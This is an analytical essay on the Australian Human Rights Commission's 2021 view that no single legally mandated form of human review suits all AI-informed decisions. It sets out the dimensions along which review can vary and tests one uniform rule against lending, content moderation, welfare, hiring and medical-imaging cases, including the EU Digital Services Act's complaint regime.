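# Why One Legal Form of Human Review Does Not Suit All AI-Informed Decisions

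## The argument and where it comes from

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), human review means that a person examines an individual decision an organisation made with the help of AI, and can change it. For example, a customer might ask a bank employee to reconsider a credit application that the bank's website rejected, or someone might challenge a welfare agency's computer-generated debt notice at a tribunal. The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, and legislators elsewhere have had to consider whether businesses in general should have to offer something similar.

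In March 2021 the Australian Human Rights Commission, the country's independent national human rights institution, advised against legally requiring a specific form of human review for businesses' AI-informed decisions, at least for now. *Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021) gives three reasons. Two concern the law that already applies to businesses. The other, which is the subject here, is more general. It is that no specific form of review would suit all AI-informed decisions, because they are so varied, could become much more numerous, and include some that people cannot make more accurately without AI.

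The report came at the end of a three-year national investigation, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's later submission to the federal government, *The Need for Human Rights-centred Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Commission did not take its view from public opinion. Farthing and colleagues themselves cite a 2020 survey of 2,866 Australian adults, conducted for the federal privacy regulator, in which 82 per cent favoured a right to human review of any decision that uses AI, "even if this costs the organisation money".

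### AI-informed decisions and human review

The Commission defined its subject, "AI-informed decision making", as a decision, or a process leading to one, that AI materially assists and that has a legal or similarly significant effect for an individual.

The definition covers the process as well as the outcome because a tool for predicting reoffending that counts race as a factor may engage someone's rights whatever sentence follows. The materiality requirement excludes trivial uses of AI, such as a manager typing up a decision in a word processor with AI features. A manager who relies on a score from an AI system has generally made an AI-informed decision. The wording about legal and similarly significant effects comes from the GDPR. The Commission cited the UK data protection regulator's reading, under which a legal effect is one that affects someone's legal status or rights, such as access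 to a social security benefit. A similarly significant effect has an equivalent impact on a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, as when a lender's website automatically refuses credit.

AI-informed decisions range from those a system makes alone to those on which it only advises, but the category excludes film recommendations and spam filters. When the Commission wrote about the breadth of these decisions, it meant the variety among decisions that matter a good deal to somebody.

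Several respondents to the Commission's earlier draft had criticised the definition. The Castan Centre (2020), a human rights law centre at Monash University, read it as excluding systems that make and carry out decisions themselves; the final report treats full automation as a clear case of material use. Crawford, Kak and Schultz (2020), writing for the AI Now Institute at New York University, argued in *Submission to the Australian Human Rights Commission* that the definition should include effects on groups and communities, since predictive policing can harm a neighbourhood without singling anyone out. The Digital Media Research Centre, or DMRC (2020), at Queensland University of Technology liked the words "materially assisted" but wanted a clearer account of what counts as a "significant effect".

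Allens Hub's *AHRC Discussion Paper on Human Rights and Technology* (2020), a submission by technology-law scholars at UNSW Sydney and their partners, criticised the draft more sharply. The draft had described AI by its resemblance to human intelligence. The submission argued that this test would include a calculator but exclude Robodebt, the Australian Government's automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments. In May 2020 the government announced refunds of $721 million to 373,000 people affected by the scheme. The final report describes AI more loosely, so that it includes some forms of automation, and uses Robodebt as a case study.

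The Commission did not want its definition written into statute. It agreed with respondents who said the law should generally regulate decisions rather than the technology behind them. But it worded some of its proposed legislation around the material use of AI, so the boundary of the definition would have mattered in practice.

The Commission thought it good practice for a business to let a person affected by an AI-informed decision have it reviewed by someone with appropriate authority, skills and information. The reviewer would have the fairly narrow job of finding and correcting errors introduced by the use of AI. The Commission distinguished this from system-level oversight, in which people check how a system performs as a whole during design, in testing and at regular intervals once it is running.

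### Why the Commission stopped short of a requirement

In Recommendation 17, the Commission asked the Australian Government to engage an expert body to issue guidance to businesses on human review, oversight and monitoring. It had in mind an AI Safety Commissioner, a new office it also proposed. The same body would advise on how to encourage good practice through voluntary standards, certification schemes and government purchasing rules. The Commission proposed these measures "in the first instance", but accepted that there might be a case for compulsion and said its view might change.

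One reason for holding back was that private decisions, such as those of a bank or an employer, have no equivalent of administrative law, which governs official decisions. An Australian who objects to a government decision may have up to three routes. The agency may reconsider the matter internally, usually through someone at least as senior as the original decision maker. Where legislation provides for it, an independent tribunal may conduct merits review, in which it decides the case afresh and can substitute its own decision. A court may conduct judicial review, which examines whether the process was lawful. If it was not, the court generally orders a new decision. The lack of a similar framework for private decisions makes a review requirement harder to design, though it could equally be seen as a reason to create one.

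For government decisions the Commission went much further. Recommendation 8 called for legislation to create or ensure a right to merits review of any AI-informed administrative decision, generally before an independent tribunal such as the then Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Many government decisions already carried such a right, so the change would have affected only AI-informed decisions that lacked one. The Commission would have allowed exceptions only where there was a demonstrated need for automation and an overwhelming public interest against tribunal review, with national security as its example. Even then it wanted the government to consider an alternative, such as review by the Ombudsman. A single right covering all of government may seem at odds with doubts about a single form of review for everything, though this right would have extended an existing system.

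The Commission also worried that automation could weaken the review people already had. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an official had used a computer program to generate a letter about a disputed tax debt. A majority of the Full Federal Court held that the letter was not a reviewable decision, because a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The dissenting judge thought the legal idea of a decision had to change to reflect how agencies now make decisions.

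The Commission's other legal reason was that businesses already answer to courts and tribunals under existing laws. If a company's AI-informed decision discriminates unlawfully, the affected person can challenge it there. But an applicant can also lose out through a simple mistake, such as a wrong income figure, without anyone breaking discrimination law. The Commission itself noted that a business must give reasons for a decision only in exceptional situations, and without reasons it is hard to find out what went wrong.

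Its proposed remedies for private decisions worked around this problem:

- Businesses would have to notify people when AI plays a material part in a significant decision about them.
- The law would presume, unless someone showed otherwise, that whoever is responsible for a decision is liable for it, however they made it.
- Courts and regulators could draw an adverse inference against a company that failed to produce information they had ordered because its technology got in the way.

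The Commission also wrote that people should be able to appeal private decisions to a body that can review and correct them. None of the five recommendations in its chapter on private-sector accountability would set up such an appeal.

### What the submissions said

The Australian Human Rights Commission had consulted on the role of people in these decisions. Its *Human Rights and Technology Project Discussion Paper Submission Form* (2020), which people could use to respond to its *Discussion Paper* (2019), included a question on how Australian law should "require or encourage the intervention by human decision makers". "Intervention" is broader than "review" because it includes joining the process while the system is still working on a case, as well as looking at the result. Some of the disagreement in the answers comes from that difference.

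Supporters of a right to human review included the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Legal Service in Queensland and the software company SAS Institute Australia. Allens Hub argued that when someone successfully challenges an automated government decision, a person should reconsider it, because running the case through the same system again will probably produce the same answer. But Allens Hub also thought the level of human involvement should depend on the decision, which is close to the view that one legal form of review does not suit every case. A system that selects targets in combat needs a great deal of human involvement because its decisions cannot be reversed. A parking fine may need none at the outset, provided that stringent review is available later. If someone wants to use AI to decide whom to marry, the law should not interfere.

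The Castan Centre, one of the respondents, opposed letting a person intervene in the system's reasoning because that might reintroduce implicit bias and make the process less efficient. But it wanted the law to require a person to review every recommendation before anyone acted on it, considering the affected individual's human rights, and to give that individual a way to request further review and contest the decision.

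Other respondents doubted that human involvement helps. According to Farthing and colleagues, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the Actuaries Institute and the Information and Privacy Commission of New South Wales pointed out that human intervention can increase the risk of error. The AI Now Institute was among those who warned that people can introduce their own prejudice. KPMG Australia and SAS were among those who observed that AI already outperforms people at some tasks, which makes it difficult to design oversight that improves the result. The Commission also listed the Castan Centre in this last group, although the Centre's answer on human intervention was about bias and efficiency, not superior accuracy.

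SAS, the Castan Centre and the AI Now Institute all appear in both camps, so this was not a dispute between industry and civil society. For each of these objections the Commission cited only the submissions themselves, which show what respondents believed but not how often reviewers make decisions worse. The objections still shaped the debate. The Commission summarised them as opposition to a general legal requirement that businesses adopt a *particular form* of human oversight, and it reasoned along the same lines.

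### The argument in premises

The Commission put that reasoning into one sentence, the last of its three reasons. Taken apart, it goes like this:

1. **Breadth:** AI already plays a material part in a very wide range of significant decisions.
2. **Expansion:** That range has almost unlimited potential to grow.
3. **Accuracy:** There are some decisions that people cannot currently make more accurately without the assistance of AI.
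4. **Conclusion:** It would be very difficult to legislate one specific form of review suitable for all types of AI-informed decision.

The argument depends on AI-informed decisions differing in ways that affect how a person should review them, so that a procedure suited to a refused loan would be wrong for a medical diagnosis or a bail assessment. The variety of these decisions is not enough on its own, because many laws apply a single rule to very different cases. One filing deadline, for example, can serve every kind of taxpayer. The Commission did not state this premise outright, but it listed the fields where AI informs decisions, among them criminal justice, advertising, recruitment, healthcare, policing and social services. The list makes the premise plausible without proving it.

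Even if a drafter surveyed every current use of AI and found a form of review that fitted them all, the next use might not fit. The Commission describes the potential growth in uses as "almost infinite", but the argument requires only that new kinds of decision will arise that the drafter could not have foreseen.

The accuracy premise covers only some decisions, and the word "currently" ties it to the technology of 2021. Elsewhere in the report, the Commission said that some AI diagnostic devices in precision medicine can be more accurate than conventional methods, while using some types of facial recognition can produce less accurate decisions. The premise also compares people who work without AI to a process that includes it. If the comparison holds, it counts against a form of review in which someone puts the system's output aside and decides the case alone, but not yet against one in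 which the reviewer keeps the output in view and checks whether the system had the right facts.

The Commission's conclusion is limited. It called requiring one specific form of human review for every type of decision "very difficult", not impossible. A legislature could avoid this difficulty by requiring one kind of review for lending and another for hiring. The Commission supported human review in general, calling it good practice for businesses and wanting to see more of it. It described jurisdictions with laws like the GDPR as having "gone further", and did not suggest that they were wrong to do so.

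This conclusion also doesn't by itself support the advice not to impose a requirement on businesses. That advice follows only if a legal duty must prescribe a specific form of review or must cover every AI-informed decision, and the Commission argued for neither premise. It also never said what counts as a specific form. The closest it came was a set of questions about the human role in any such system: how much of the process runs without supervision, whether a person can overturn and replace the result, what information that person receives and whether they are qualified to understand it, and how far people monitor the system as a whole.

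## What counts as a form of human review

Whether one form of human review could suit every AI-informed decision depends on how narrowly we define a form. One form obviously suits them all if "a person looks at the decision" counts as a form. If every small difference in procedure creates a new form, no form suits even two branches of the same bank, and the Australian Human Rights Commission's conclusion that no single form suits every decision is true but trivial.

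A more useful definition lies between these extremes. A form of review is one set of answers to seven questions: what the review is for, what triggers it, when it happens, who does it, what they see, what they may change, and what test they apply to the decision. Each question has at least two quite different answers.

| Choice | One setting | A contrasting setting |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find and correct mistakes | Hear the affected person |
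| Trigger | Every decision | Only a contested decision |
| Timing | Before the decision takes effect | Afterwards |
| Reviewer | An employee of the organisation that decided | An independent tribunal |
| Information | Only what the system used | Also whatever the affected person wants to add |
| Power | Replace the decision | Send it back for someone to make again |
| Test | What is the right decision? | Did something go wrong in making this one? |

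Even if each choice had only two settings, there would be 128 combinations. Some are barely workable. For example, a complaint can trigger a review before the decision takes effect only if the organisation first tells the person what it intends to do. But enough remain that two laws could both require "human review" and have little else in common.

### Why the settings matter

What triggers a review determines whose cases a reviewer sees. Many social media platforms, for example, let users appeal the removal of a post. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes a survey in which the researcher Myers West found 245 users who had chosen not to appeal. Some didn't know how, and others expected no reply. The 230 who did appeal also had difficulties, and some said the platform had told them they could appeal but not how. Review on request therefore misses any mistakes in the cases of people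 who never ask. Reviewing every decision would include those cases, but it would leave reviewers much less time for each one.

People also disagree about who should carry out the review. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed submissions from organisations and individuals to a separate Australian consultation on ethical principles for AI. Some respondents favoured review inside the organisation that runs the system, since it is usually best placed to reverse the decision. The software company Adobe objected that this could burden small businesses. Others wanted an independent reviewer, though respondents also pointed out that going to court is expensive and inefficient. Lyons and colleagues found no consensus on what a review should look like or who should manage it.

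The order in which reviewers see information can matter as much as the amount. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in its report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Some radiology departments encourage clinicians to make an initial judgement before they see the system's. The aim is to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. A clinician who sees the output first ends up with the same information but has reviewed the case differently.

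A reviewer may have formal authority to change a decision but little practical ability to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers had formal authority to override the result. But according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to override it, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. These advisers might still have satisfied a law that required only "a person with authority to change the decision".

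The test the reviewer applies is the easiest choice to overlook. A tribunal conducting merits review asks what the right decision is, while a reviewer checking for error asks whether the original decision maker got something wrong. If a case could reasonably have gone either way, the reviewer checking for error will leave the decision in place, but the tribunal may well reverse it.

How finely to describe a setting remains a matter of judgement. A radiologist who checks a scan and a credit analyst who checks a loan are different reviewers if described in detail, but both fit the looser description "someone with relevant expertise". A looser description makes it easier to find a form of review that suits every setting, but it is less useful to a hospital or a bank deciding what to do.

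### Five arrangements that share a name

People use "human review" for at least five arrangements. Three appear in the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, and *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) presents the White Paper's examples together. Under *approval before effect*, the system's output has no consequences until a person has checked and validated it, as with a refusal of social security benefits. Under *reconsideration on request*, the output takes effect immediately but a person can review it afterwards, as with a rejected credit card application. Under *monitoring with power to intervene*, a person watches the system run and can stop it, as with a driverless car that has a stop button.

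An *appeal to an outside body* moves the case out of the organisation that made the decision, usually after reconsideration. In the consultation that Lyons and colleagues studied, the Law Council of Australia proposed that challenges to government decisions go first to internal review, then to an independent regulator, and then to judicial review. For private decisions, it proposed internal dispute resolution followed by referral to a regulator.

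*System-level oversight* is different in kind because it doesn't require anyone to re-examine a particular person's case. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist reviews what the tool has flagged and decides what to do for the patient, while a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in how well the tool performs. This monitoring may protect many future patients, but it doesn't help someone whose haemorrhage the tool has already missed.

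Monitoring falls between the two. The person watching can change an individual output, but most outputs go through without close examination. Sampling is also hard to classify. An organisation with too many decisions to check may have people re-examine a selection, which can look like ordinary review for the cases selected. The EDPS points out that sampling normally happens after the decisions have taken effect, and that errors in the other cases may go unnoticed. Sampling is therefore a form of system-level oversight for most of the people affected.

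### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the literature sorts these arrangements by where a person stands in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and produces an output. An expert group appointed by the European Commission defined three such terms in its non-binding ethics guidelines of 2019, and the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) repeats them:

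- A *human in the loop* intervenes in every decision cycle of the system.
- A *human on the loop* can intervene while the system is being designed, and monitors it in operation.
- A *human in command* oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its wider social and legal effects, and decides when and how to use it, if at all. This can include making sure that someone is able to override its decisions.

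The definition of the first term includes the caveat that intervention in every cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". This is a reason against making approval of every decision before it takes effect the universal form of review, but not against review on request, which involves a person only in contested cases. The European Commission added that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more extensive testing and stricter governance it needs. On that view, work on the system as a whole can partly make up for less attention to individual decisions.

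The loop terms would be awkward to use in a statute, partly because writers define them differently. In the 2019 definitions, a person "on the loop" also takes part in designing the system. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), that person monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, while a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Lazcoz and de Hert describe the person who reconsiders a credit card refusal as "out of the loop", a term other writers use only for systems with no human involvement.

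Another difficulty is that the terms describe a person's position in relation to the machine but leave out the person the decision affects. The three definitions do not distinguish an employee who re-examines a refusal as a matter of routine from one who does so because the applicant complained. They also do not mention an appeal to anyone outside the organisation.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) try to keep the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" usable by giving them causal meanings. On their account, a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them. This role is *constitutive*, like that of a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but they can prevent, modify or override one. This role is *corrective*, like that of a switch.

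Two companies might use a recruitment system that draws up a shortlist every Friday. One sends the list only if a manager approves it, while the other sends it at five o'clock unless a manager objects. The managers may look at the same screen and spend the same few minutes on it, but if both are off sick, the first company sends no list and the second sends whatever the system produced.

The classification depends on which decision is being considered. Suppose a lender's employee must sign every loan the system approves, while refusals go out automatically. The employee is necessary for approvals but has no role in refusals. An applicant who is told that "a person is involved in all our lending" could easily think that a person also reviews refusals.

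Baum and Laux say that neither position guarantees a good review. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything is a necessary part of each decision but oversees nothing. They argue that genuine oversight is a corrective role that also requires preparation and a real ability to intervene. One person can hold both roles, but an employee who helps to run a process may lack the distance to criticise it. They suggest appointing a separate overseer at another level of the organisation, or using a design that shows the employee where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

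Baum and Laux divide corrective involvement by timing. A person may intervene before a particular output takes effect, inspect the system periodically and change how it behaves in future, or set limits in advance. Reconsideration on request, a common kind of review, does none of these things. It comes after a refusal has taken effect, and it aims to change that refusal rather than the system's future behaviour. This gap is mostly a consequence of their focus on systems in operation rather than a flaw, but it means that a drafter can use the distinction to determine whether a decision can happen without a person, but not what the person should be trying to achieve.

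### What the person is for

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price write that policymakers who put a person into an automated process rarely say what they want that person to do. The professors list nine possible roles, which can overlap, and don't regard the list as exhaustive.

The most familiar role of a human reviewer is corrective. A reviewer may catch plain mistakes. When Michigan automated its search for unemployment benefit fraud, the system accused people and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. An audit later found an error rate of 93 per cent, compared with 44 per cent where a person had reviewed the accusation. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so review may not explain the whole gap, and 44 per cent is still a high error rate. A reviewer may also adapt a sound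 general prediction to an unusual case, such as when an estimate of surgical risk assumes blood transfusions but the patient's religion forbids them. Or a reviewer may counteract bias, for instance by verifying facial recognition matches because the technology is less accurate for Black women than for white men.

Two of the roles concern how an organisation treats the people it makes decisions about. In a *justificatory* role, a person gives reasons that help the affected person decide whether to live with a decision or contest it. In a *dignitary* role, a person's involvement keeps the decision from treating the affected person as a mere object. Some people think that human involvement shows respect in itself, while others value it for what it makes possible, such as a chance to put one's side of the story. This matters to a drafter because on the first view, a person's presence may be enough,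 but on the second, that person must also do something.

In an *accountability* role, a person bears legal or moral responsibility for the outcome. In a *resilience* role, a person takes over when the system fails, as a pilot does when an autopilot malfunctions. A person can also supply *friction* by slowing a dangerously fast process, or act as an *interface* between the system and its users. A "warm body" is there to preserve a human job, and a "stand-in" is there as proof that someone has done something about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many of the people now in such systems are stand-ins.

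Several of these people are not reviewing anything. A customer service representative who passes on a system's answer, for example, has an interface role but cannot change the answer. Even the more serious roles require different abilities, as Crootof and colleagues explain. A person who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who gives reasons needs some insight into how the system reached the result but no power to change it. Someone whose function is to absorb blame, a "liability sponge", may only need to be present.

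They conclude that no single regulation suits all these systems. The Australian Human Rights Commission had reached a similar view, but based it on the variety of decisions. The variety of purposes is a separate problem, because it would remain even if AI only ever made one kind of decision.

### One refused loan, three reviews

Suppose a lender's AI system refuses a woman's application for a $20,000 car loan. Her income is $6,400 a month, but the system misread her bank statements and recorded $4,600. If the purpose of review is to find an error, the reviewer must be able to trace the figure to its source and understand how the lender scores applications. The EDPS cites credit scoring for mortgages as work that may be impossible to oversee without expert knowledge. The reviewer needs the application, the statements, a record of what the system used and the lender's criteria, and checks whether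 those criteria, applied to the correct facts, would have produced a different answer. The reviewer must be able to change the result, but can work for the lender and may never need to speak to the applicant.

Now suppose every figure is right. The woman missed four repayments two years ago because she was in hospital, and the system counted them as it would anyone else's. An expert in the lender's data will find nothing to correct. If the purpose of review is to hear her, she needs a reviewer with the discretion to depart from the usual criteria, and the most important information is what she can add to the file. She also needs to know beforehand why the lender refused her. As Crootof and colleagues put it, people can tell their own stories only if they know the stories they have to counter. The reviewer would naturally ask whether the lender should make the loan given everything she has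 said, which amounts to a fresh decision.

A lender might save money by offering an employee who listens sympathetically and explains the refusal but cannot reverse it. That may be worth having for someone who thinks human contact is respectful in itself. But it gives the woman no chance of getting the loan, and it is not review if reviewing a decision means being able to change it. A hearing that could reverse the refusal has drawbacks too. National Australia Bank, a respondent quoted by Lyons and colleagues, warned that when a person remakes a contested decision, the process becomes open to bias and harder to reproduce. Two applicants with the same history could get different answers because one tells the story better.

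Deciding who is responsible requires a reviewer with authority over the lending system, such as a senior executive, or an outside adjudicator who can hold the lender to account. They need to know who chose the system's cutoff score for refusing loans, how the lender tested the system, and what it did about earlier complaints, most of which is not in the woman's file. They would ask whether the lender and its staff acted as they should have, and the answer may have little to do with whether she should get the loan. An untested system could have refused her correctly, and the refusal could be a mistake even if everyone took reasonable care.

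The lender could instead have a junior employee sign every refusal before it goes out. That puts a name on each decision, but Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls this "quasi-automation", an automatic process in which a person only rubber-stamps the result. Crootof and colleagues think a person can legitimately bear responsibility if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. An employee with hundreds of refusals to sign by the end of the day probably lacks at least the time.

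A single senior analyst who understands the system, meets the applicant and answers for the result might come close to serving all three purposes, at some expense. But even this analyst would need to know which test to apply. In the hospital case, a reviewer who looks only for errors must uphold the refusal, because the system had its facts right and applied the lender's criteria correctly. The Australian Human Rights Commission had roughly this kind of review in mind when it recommended human review as good practice. A reviewer who decides afresh may give the woman her loan. If a statute entitles her to "human review" without specifying which kind, the lender will choose unless a regulator or a court does.

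## How the decisions differ and why that changes the review they need

The Australian Human Rights Commission's first premise is that AI informs a very wide range of significant decisions, which few people would dispute. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of an inquiry report, records evidence about systems that allocate government services, help doctors with diagnosis, assess job applicants and draw up staff rosters. It is harder to tell which differences between these decisions change the review they need, since not all of them do. A refused car loan and a refused boat loan, for example, could go to the same analyst.

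The Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, made an argument much like the Commission's to US state legislators in 2021. In *Automated Decision-Making Systems*, it warned that a "one size fits all" law would burden some uses of automation needlessly and regulate others too weakly. Its argument relies partly on traffic signals and wastewater plants, which the Australian definition excludes because they don't make significant decisions about individuals. It also listed questions for legislators, such as what data a system uses and whether it replaces a human decision maker or only assists one. Those questions help settle which systems a law should cover, but different questions are needed to work out how a person should review the decisions it covers.

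### Six differences that affect review

The number of decisions mostly affects what triggers a review. A university that expels six students a year can have a senior person review every case. A bank that screens card payments makes far too many decisions for that, so its staff can review only some of them, usually the ones that people complain about.

When review should happen depends on how soon a decision causes harm and whether that harm can be undone. Someone whose welfare benefit stops may miss the rent within a week, and getting the money back a month later won't restore the tenancy. A platform that wrongly removes a holiday video can put it back with little lost. Where harm is both quick and permanent, there is a strong case for review before the decision takes effect. A reviewer who acts later needs a different power, such as ordering compensation, because replacing the decision no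 longer achieves much. But waiting for review can also cause harm, as when a warning about bleeding in a patient's brain sits in a queue until a reviewer is free.

Some decisions can later be shown to be clearly right or wrong, as when a cardholder confirms that she made the purchase or a biopsy shows that a lump was harmless. An organisation that receives such answers can measure how often its system and its reviewers err, which makes system-level oversight much more useful. But an employer never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job, so a review has to examine the reasoning, specifically whether the decision maker considered the right things and treated similar applicants alike.

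The amount of discretion a decision involves affects both the choice of reviewer and the test they should apply. If a benefit stops when a person's savings pass a fixed limit, a reviewer needs to know the correct balance, and two competent reviewers should agree. They may well disagree about whether a joke amounts to harassment, so a reviewer who decides that question again may only be replacing one defensible judgement with another. An organisation might respond by using a panel, or by telling reviewers to leave any reasonable decision in place.

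The last difference is whether reversing a decision hurts someone else. A lender that reverses a refusal bears most of the risk itself. A platform that restores a post may expose the person the post attacks, and an employer that gives a job to one applicant takes it from another. When a reversal could hurt someone else, the reviewer needs information from that person's side as well as the complainant's, and there is more reason to use a reviewer who is independent of everyone involved.

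### One rule applied to five decisions

Suppose a legislature required a qualified person to re-decide every AI-informed decision before it takes effect. "Qualified" here can mean having the "authority and competence to change the decision". *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, explains that European data protection guidance treats human involvement as meaningful only if the person has both. The rule specifies the trigger (every decision), the timing (before the decision takes effect), the reviewer's power (to replace the result) and the test (what is the right decision?). It doesn't specify the review's purpose or what the reviewer sees.

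The table compares five decisions. Its entries are rough judgements about typical cases.

| Decision | Number | Time before harm | Can someone undo it? | Does a right answer emerge? | Discretion | Whom a reversal may hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked card payment | Very large | Seconds | Usually | Usually, when the customer replies | Little | The bank or shop, if it was fraud |
| Removed social media post | Very large | Minutes to days | Yes, though its moment may have passed | Rarely | Often a lot | Anyone the post attacks |
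| Suspended welfare benefit | Moderate | Days | The lost money, but not an eviction | Often, from income records | Usually little | Hardly anyone |
| Job shortlist | Large for each vacancy | Days to weeks | Until someone gets the job | Almost never | A lot | Another applicant |
| Flagged medical scan | Moderate | Minutes to months | Only before treatment | Often, from later tests | Some | Patients further down the queue |

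**The blocked card payment.** A bank's fraud system declines a payment while the customer is standing at the till. The rule can't help her, because the payment stays blocked while she waits for a reviewer. If the bank lets suspicious payments through until someone has checked them, thieves will leave with the goods. Both options have consequences before the review, so the words "before the decision takes effect" don't mean much here. The customer also knows whether she is making the payment, so a text message asking her to confirm it is quicker and more reliable than a fraud analyst's opinion. Staff can help afterwards if the message doesn't solve the problem. One declined coffee is probably not a significant decision about anybody, but a card that stops working abroad might be, if it leaves a traveller without a bed for the night.

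Both ways of applying the rule to post removals cause harm. If a platform must leave a flagged post up until a person has made a fresh decision, a threat or someone's intimate photographs will stay online and other users will copy them. If the platform may hide the post in the meantime, it has in effect removed it without review. The rule works better for closing an account that somebody relies on for income, because a mistake would seriously harm the user and the platform can usually wait a day unless the account is dangerous.

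Of these decisions, the rule best suits suspending a benefit. The agency's system flags possible undeclared income, but the recipient is already receiving payments, so the agency can keep paying while an official checks. A wrong suspension may leave the recipient without food, whereas a delay costs the agency a few more payments, some of which it may recover.

Even so, an official who re-decides from the same file may repeat the same mistake. For example, the income may have belonged to someone with a similar name, which the recipient could explain if asked. The Australian Council of Social Service told the Parliament of Australia's inquiry that people need reasons for a decision, a reasonable opportunity to challenge it and information about where to get help. An official could comply with the rule without providing any of these. The rule would also delay payments to people whose claims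 are approved, because an agency whose system can approve a new claim in minutes would have to wait for an official to re-decide it before making the first payment. A legislature could avoid this delay by limiting the rule to decisions that go against the applicant, but this would not help with the other cases.

Suppose an employer receives 400 job applications and its system shortlists eight. If a recruiter reads those eight before inviting the applicants to interviews, that may look like compliance, but the recruiter hasn't examined the system's 392 rejections. The recruiter also can't properly re-decide one rejection in isolation, because a place on the shortlist depends on how an applicant compares with everyone else. Re-deciding all 400 applications at five minutes each would take about 33 hours, and the employer would then be doing by hand the work it bought the system to do.

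Individual review is also a poor way to find the most worrying faults. Evidence to the Australian inquiry described an Amazon recruitment tool that systematically marked down women for technical jobs because it had been trained mostly on men's résumés. A recruiter who re-read one woman's résumé might disagree with her score without suspecting a pattern. The Law Council of Australia proposed random audits by people to look for errors and bias in automated decisions, particularly for groups who may struggle to get legal help. For shortlists, audits are a better way to start than re-deciding each application. But an audit doesn't get a particular applicant an interview, so someone still has to handle her complaint, preferably before the employer fills the post. The Victorian Trades Hall Council would instead ban the use of AI to hire, fire, discipline or promote workers.

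When a system marks a possible tumour, the rule matches what doctors say they want. The Australian Medical Association told the same inquiry that a clinician should always make the ultimate decision on patient care, and the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists said final decisions follow a discussion between doctor and patient. Surgery is hard to undo, and there is usually time for a doctor to look at the image first.

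The rule causes problems for scans that the system doesn't flag. If "nothing found" counts as a decision, a radiologist must read every scan and the system saves no reading time. If it doesn't, the rule gives no protection to the patient whose tumour the system missed, who needs it most. Urgent cases need another exception. A system that moves a suspected haemorrhage to the top of the radiologist's list should do so immediately, because its purpose is to get a qualified person to look sooner. The rule also assumes that the radiologist's fresh decision is better than the system's, which depends on how accurate each of them is.

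One rule suits the benefit case fairly well, suits part of the scan case, and makes little sense at the till. Defining "qualified" better would not change this, because most of the failures come from the timing of the review and the requirement to review every decision.

### The workload

Volume is the easiest of the six differences to quantify. Suppose an organisation makes a million decisions a day and a person spends two minutes reviewing each, for a total of two million minutes. If each reviewer spends 400 minutes a day on cases, the organisation needs 5,000 reviewers every day. If a person reviews only contested decisions, and 1 per cent are contested, 50 reviewers can handle the 10,000 cases. Contested cases are likely to be harder, but even at 20 minutes each, the organisation would need only 500 reviewers.

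Content moderation in Europe involves well over a million decisions a day. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, requires platforms to send the European Commission their reasons for each decision to remove or restrict content. The Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3,804,771,378 of these statements from 367 platforms for the 180 days up to early September 2026, or about 21 million a day. Platforms described 43 per cent of the decisions as fully automated. Spending two minutes reviewing each decision would take roughly 106,000 reviewers a day. Reviewing only the fully automated ones would still take about 45,000.

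Most of these decisions concern products for sale rather than people's opinions or personal photographs. *EU · DSA Transparency Database*, an independent dashboard built from the same data, shows that a few marketplaces account for most of the volume. Google Shopping alone removed hundreds of millions of product listings in a month. Many of those removals would not count as significant decisions about an individual, so the total exaggerates the work that the imagined rule would create, though even a small fraction of the total would require a great deal of it.

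### What the Digital Services Act requires instead

Under the DSA, by contrast, a complaint triggers the review. Article 20 allows a platform to remove a post at once and without human involvement, but for at least six months afterwards the platform must let the user complain electronically and free of charge. Someone who reported a post has the same right if the platform leaves it up, so the target of an abusive post can contest that decision.

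If a complaint gives sufficient grounds to think the post was neither illegal nor against the platform's terms, the platform must reverse its decision "without undue delay". It must always send the user a reasoned decision and mention other ways to seek redress. The text, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires "appropriately qualified staff" to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids platforms to leave them entirely to software. But supervisors don't necessarily read each post, so a platform could let software propose answers to complaints while staff oversee the process.

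A user who is still unhappy can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21. The final text of the law (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires the service to be free to users or available for a nominal fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and its decision does not bind the platform. To prevent overload, Article 23 requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, after first warning them.

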